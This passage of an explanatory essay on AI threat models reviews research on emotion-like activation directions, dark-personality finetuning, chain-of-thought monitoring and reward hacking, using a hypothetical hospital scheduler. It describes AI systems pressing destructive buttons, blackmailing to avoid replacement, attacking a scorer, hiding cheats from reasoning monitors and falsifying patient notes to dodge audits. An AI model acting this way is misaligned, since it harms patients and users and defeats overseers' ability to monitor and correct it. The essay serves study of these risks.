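An independent study, *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), found a direction in the activations of all 25 models it examined that separates descriptions of pain, including grief and humiliation, from descriptions of fear, other negative emotions and bad news. Activation along this direction rose when someone mistreated the model in a conversation, but not when a user described their own suffering.

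The researchers then let models from the Qwen 2.5 family choose between buttons. Some buttons deleted the user's photos, another model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or the model's own weights. Without intervention, the models chose these buttons in 0–5% of trials. When the researchers steered the models towards pain, or trained them further to produce a similar effect, the models chose them in 51–94% of trials, even if the button offered nothing in return. Steering towards fear or in random directions had much less effect. The model with 32 billion weights still answered factual questions as accurately as before, so pain didn't seem to make it generally confused.

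Tagliabue and colleagues think that the pain direction mostly disrupts the model's avoidance of harm, rather than making it try to escape the pain. If they are right, an emotion-like state can weaken a model's restraint without giving it a motive, whereas in humans, emotions such as fear and pity are among the main restraints.

But lost restraint doesn't explain everything. When the researchers told the model with 32 billion weights to choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time. A model merely indifferent to harm should have chosen it about half the time, so something seems to have pushed this one towards harm. With enough steering, the models also wrote about being worthless and having failed morally, so perhaps this model was acting as it would expect a person in that state to act.

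### Dark personalities from a questionnaire

Models can also take on a callous character with very little training. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) studied three personality traits: psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people strategically. In it, 318 people answered questionnaires and did tasks such as lying for money, gambling and judging moral dilemmas. The trait that best connected the three was *affective dissonance*, or feeling pleasure when others suffer, which is a misdirected emotion rather than a lack of emotion.

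The researchers then trained language models on answers to questionnaires of this kind. Training on as few as 36 items changed how the models responded to other tests, and the changes resembled the differences between people with and without dark traits. The models hadn't seen those tests in training, so they can't have just memorised the answers.

This suggests that models already contain something like a sketch of a callous person, which a little training can bring out. It is weaker evidence about how models act, because they were answering text-based tests rather than doing a job. It also doesn't show that such a character caused the blackmail or the attack on Hugging Face. The models in those cases had not been trained on questionnaires about dark personality traits, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were, if anything, unusually loyal to each other.

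### Goals, imitation or both

Goal pursuit alone may explain the misbehaviour. This explanation fits the Hugging Face attack best, because the agents' plans focused on the scorer and they were willing to try almost anything that might help. It also fits the simulated blackmail, which rarely occurred without a conflict or a threat. It explains less well why a model would resist an equally well-meaning successor, or press a harmful button when it gains nothing by doing so.

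The models may instead have been imitating emotional people, which would explain those two results and the effect of calm on Gemma. But human writing also includes many cold schemers, so a model could copy a blackmailer from a spy novel without any state resembling desperation.

A mixture of goals and emotion-like states seems more likely than either alone. A goal may give the model a reason to act, while an emotion-like state affects which options it considers and how much weight it gives its scruples. The proportions probably vary by case, and there is hardly any direct evidence about what happened inside the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

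An experiment could distinguish the three readings, which predict different results, by varying the goal and the emotion-like state independently in the same model and the same fictional company.

| | Goal pursuit alone | Emotional imitation alone | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal under threat, desperation suppressed | As much blackmail as before | Little or none | Less than before |
| Nothing under threat, desperation induced | None | Frequent blackmail | Some, but less than with a threat |

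The experiment would need random pushes of the same strength, and many more than 15 runs per condition. "Desperate" also partly means having no other way out, so pushing the model towards calm might make it think it has one. It would then stop using blackmail because blackmail no longer seemed necessary, as we would expect if it were pursuing a goal. The researchers would have to ask the steered model how likely it was to be replaced and what else it could do, and check that the steering hadn't changed its answers.

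To test whether unemotional imitation explains the misbehavior, researchers would have to change what the model learned from. They could train two otherwise identical models, one on text without stories about blackmail or machines that resist being switched off. That would be expensive, and every such story would be hard to remove.

These results don't show whether a model feels anything. An agent can write "OH MY GOD!" because people write that when they make a discovery. A direction for pain shows that the model distinguishes pain from other things and that the distinction affects its choices, but any good predictor of human writing might need that distinction. Tagliabue and colleagues found the direction even in small models that nobody had yet trained to act as assistants, and they leave open whether any of the models is conscious. Steering could change a model's choices in the same way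 whether or not it felt anything.

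## What should AI threat models take from this?

A *threat model* is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by what route, and what would prevent it. Journalists who describe AI as a threat often compare it to a psychopath. In 2018, for example, they reported on Norman, a "psychopath AI" that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had trained on captions about people dying. The comparison is useful in that it doesn't imply a machine must be angry to be dangerous, but it can mislead in other ways because psychopathic people aren't much like the machines in question.

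### Amoral calculators

In *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, a paper on moral and criminal responsibility, Nerantzi (2025) argues that psychopathic people and AI agents are both "amoral calculators" that lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion but can still work out how to achieve their goals. They lack these emotions for different reasons, since a psychopathic person could in principle feel guilt, while nobody has shown that an AI system can feel anything. Nerantzi is describing a textbook AI agent, which chooses whatever action has the best expected outcome. If its goal is to win at chess, it might blackmail its opponent.

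Diagnosed psychopaths fit this description badly. They get angry and chase rewards, and impulsiveness and a lack of realistic long-term plans both raise a person's PCL-R score. Nerantzi therefore limits the comparison to "successful" psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative without being erratic. But there isn't much evidence about such people, and the high scorers in Babiak's study of managers weren't especially successful. Nerantzi also relies on Blair's moral/conventional test, whose results have been hard to replicate.

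The motives don't match well either. Nerantzi describes both agents as calculating their own interest, but a system that runs a solvent plant is trying to finish the company's batch. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable adds that human sociopaths at least fear what might happen to them, while an AI system has no fear of pain or death to hold it back.

The comparison to a psychopath describes only an agent that is good at pursuing a goal and feels no guilt about it. Such an agent is worth planning for, but the label encourages people to look for cruelty and a love of danger, which it may not have.

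### One waiting list, two schedulers

Crable imagines an AI program that schedules operations and starts to favour patients whose insurance pays more over the sickest. Suppose a hospital installs such a program. In one version, the program hates a heart surgeon, Dr Lindqvist, because she keeps overruling it. In the other, it feels no hostility towards anyone, and the hospital scores it on income per hour of operating time. In both versions, patients die waiting for new heart valves.

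| | Hostile scheduler | Indifferent scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the harm? | Dr Lindqvist overrules it again | An insurer cuts what it pays for heart valves |
| Who is affected? | Dr Lindqvist's patients | Anyone with that insurer who needs a valve |
| What are the warning signs? | Threats, and bad results for one surgeon | Rising income and longer waits for some patients |
| Do penalties deter it? | Only if it minds them more than it wants revenge | Yes, if they lower its score and it expects to be caught |
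| When does it stop? | When it has had its revenge | When delaying those patients no longer pays |

The hospital could guard against the hostile scheduler by watching how the program responds to people who cross it. That wouldn't work against the indifferent scheduler, which could do harm without being provoked, for example after a clerk updates a price list. The hospital would instead have to examine how it scores the program and look for behavior that would score well but that nobody wants.

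The same question helps identify the victims. The hostile scheduler chooses Dr Lindqvist's patients because harming them hurts her. The indifferent scheduler harms whoever suffers when its score leaves something out, and they may not know the program exists. The number of victims depends on how many people the insurer covers, not on how strongly the program feels.

The indifferent scheduler is easier to stop in one respect, because it has no grudge. If the insurer restored its old payments, the delays would end that afternoon. They would also end if the program found a harmless way to earn more, such as filling cancelled appointments. But it would never tire of delaying patients, and an apology from Dr Lindqvist, which might satisfy the hostile scheduler, would not stop it.

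Hostility still belongs in a threat model, because people can use AI systems to hurt someone they hate. But in those cases the hostility is the user's, so checking the AI system's motives might not reveal it.

### What a penalty has to beat

Nerantzi suggests that agents that can't suffer might still have economic motives to avoid punishment. Suppose that delaying a valve operation earns the hospital £4,000 and that an audit catches one delay in ten. If the hospital subtracts a fine of £50,000 from the program's score for each delay the audit catches, the expected fine per delay is £5,000. This exceeds the gain, so the indifferent scheduler books the operation on time. A vengeful scheduler might accept the loss, as people sometimes pay to punish someone who has cheated them.

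Now suppose the program can alter a patient's notes to make the case look less urgent. This uses £500 worth of operating time but cuts the chance of detection to one in a hundred. The expected cost of delaying the patient is now £500 + 0.01 × £50,000, or £1,000, so the program delays the patient and falsifies the notes. A £50,000 fine would be enough to prevent the delay if the program couldn't edit the notes, but because it can, the fine would have to exceed £350,000.

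Crable similarly argues that threatening to shut down an AI system may only give it a reason to avoid detection. It also matters who pays a fine, because fining the hospital would not change the program's behavior unless somebody included the fine in the program's score.

### Warning signs that disappear

If the scheduler writes out its reasoning, the hospital might catch it by reading a line such as "delay the valve patients to raise income". The hospital might then want to penalise the program for writing such lines. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

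Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of cheats also rose by 26%, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

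This was a small run and not part of any model Google released. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model went on mentioning its cheats about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused it to stop mentioning them. Training had made the model less likely to write certain things, which didn't require it to be ashamed or afraid of getting caught.

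Other developers have run into the same problem. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper on reading models' "chain of thought", found that light pressure on the reasoning could reduce cheating, but too much taught models to hide their intentions and keep cheating. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for making this kind of mistake more than once.

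Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring even if developers do nothing to alter it. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that better underlying models can solve more problems without writing anything down, and that some kinds of training give models more control over what they write. These are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they suggest that more capable systems will be harder to monitor this way. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from pre-release tests of models.

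So a threat model should also include warning signs in what a system does, and small cheats may be one of them. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after models were trained to cheat on tasks where cheating did only minor harm, their cheating on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Even without this training, Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini cheated on more than half of the tasks where cheating required causing serious harm and evading oversight. The tasks were artificial and rather similar, so the figures may not carry over to real work. But a hospital that catches its AI scheduler falsifying the figures for cancelled appointments should probably not treat it as a minor fault.

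The hospital could also run a copy of the scheduler on the old price list. If the valve patients moved back up, the payments were causing the delays, whatever explanation the program had written.

### Machines that would mind

Some researchers want to give AI systems a restraint modelled on emotion. In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues argue that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise feelings and respond politely, which a sociopath can also do. They think a machine needs to be vulnerable itself before it can have the kind of empathy that prevents harm.

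Damasio, one of the group, has a patent on his idea for a machine that regulates its own internal condition. As Crable describes it, harmful actions would upset the balance of the variables that represent the machine's "health", and good ones would restore it. Damasio says the machine must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

For the scheduler, this would mean subtracting points for any harm it predicts. If a delay raised a patient's chance of dying by one percentage point, the program would give up the £4,000 as long as a death counted for more than £400,000 in its score. Falsifying the notes wouldn't help, because the program would still predict the added risk. Nobody would have to list every harmful act in advance. Jonas Kaplan, another of the group, told Crable that a model flexible enough to do useful things its makers didn't anticipate will also be able to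 do bad ones.

That is an advantage over a list of forbidden acts. But if the program loses points only when it predicts a death, training might teach it to make fewer such predictions. It would then resemble Soltes's executives, who never thought about their victims. Giving a machine a "health" to protect could also give it a reason to resist being switched off, the survival instinct that Zador and LeCun were glad machines lacked. The designers would have to make sure that switching it off didn't count as damage.

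In August 2025, the Nobel laureate and neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested building something like maternal instincts into AI. He argued that a mother controlled by her baby is the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He thinks that if machines become much cleverer than people, people will be safe only if the machines care about them. Hinton admitted he didn't know how to do this technically. LeCun, who disagrees with him about much else, said he had long proposed something similar, with empathy and submission to humans built in as guardrails. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li thought Hinton had framed the problem wrongly and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency.

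Li's worry is reasonable, since mothers often overrule small children for their own good. Maternal care also favors the mother's own young. A nursing rat will attack a stranger that comes near her nest, and a machine that cared for its owner in this way might be dangerous to everyone else.

Empathy can also make decisions less fair. In a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, people heard about Sheri, a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment. They could move her ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. About a third of those asked to stay objective moved her up, compared with about three-quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt. An AI scheduler with this sort of empathy might favour whichever patient had written the most moving letter.

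Emotion can also push an agent towards harm. When Tagliabue and colleagues steered language models towards pain, the models became far more likely to press harmful buttons. Damasio's machine would adjust its own behaviour to keep its variables in balance, whereas the researchers imposed the pain from outside. Still, the result is a good reason to test a vulnerable machine when it is failing as well as when it is doing well.

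Adding empathy may also be harder than removing it. Roshni Lulla told Crable that chatbots readily take on dark personalities when prompted, but strongly prosocial prompts leave them "just kind of neutral".

### Restraint without feeling

In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) argues that people know murder is wrong because they know what suffering feels like, and that this requires a biological nervous system, which nothing artificial can replace. In his view, a machine might act lovingly because it had calculated that doing so served its goals, but it would stop as soon as the calculation changed.

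Stewart may be right that such a machine wouldn't understand why murder is wrong. The more urgent problem for the patients is whether anything stops the machine, and feeling isn't a very reliable safeguard. Many of Milgram's volunteers were plainly distressed and carried on anyway. Stewart's worry about changing calculations applies to any penalty inside a score, as the falsified notes show, but not in the same way to a rule that somebody else enforces. If the hospital's computer won't postpone an urgent operation without a doctor's signature, the scheduler's motives hardly matter as long as it can't forge the signature or decide which operations count as urgent.

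Such rules cover only what their writers thought of. A machine could have both the rules and a general concern for people without feeling anything. The concern could cover unforeseen cases, and the rules could protect patients if the concern fails.

### A scheduler under pressure

Not every unfeeling machine is a threat. A pocket calculator feels nothing, and even among violent offenders, coldness on its own is weak evidence of danger. People who build threat models should therefore assess a system's goal, abilities, opportunities and restraints before considering what it feels. The behaviour of AI systems may also be improving. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If so, developers seem able to strengthen restraint without first giving a machine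 real feelings.

But a threat model for a cold, calculating agent may not be enough for today's language models, some of which have emotion-like states that affect what they do. Suppose the managers tell the scheduler on Monday that they will replace it on Friday if any patient has been waiting more than 18 weeks. There aren't enough surgeons to meet that target. A purely goal-driven program might mark some untreated patients as treated, because that is the only way to meet it. A program in a state resembling desperation might do the same thing more readily, or do something that doesn't help it at all, such as deleting the list.

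This calls for a second threat model that covers failures under pressure. The triggers would include impossible targets, threats of replacement and repeated failure. The harm needn't serve a purpose, so anyone within reach might be a victim. Researchers could look for warning signs inside the AI system, though a state they can detect may have little influence on the system's behavior.

The two threat models can lead to opposite recommendations. A heavier penalty for missing the target makes sense against a calculating scheduler if it can meet the target honestly and has no easier way to cheat. The same penalty might backfire with a scheduler that behaves worse under pressure, though the evidence for that is still thin because it comes mostly from steering experiments and not from models at work. The hospital doesn't have to settle the matter before Friday, because it can let the scheduler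 report that the target is impossible and make sure an honest report scores better than a false one. This gives a calculating scheduler no reason to falsify the list and takes some of the pressure off a desperate one.
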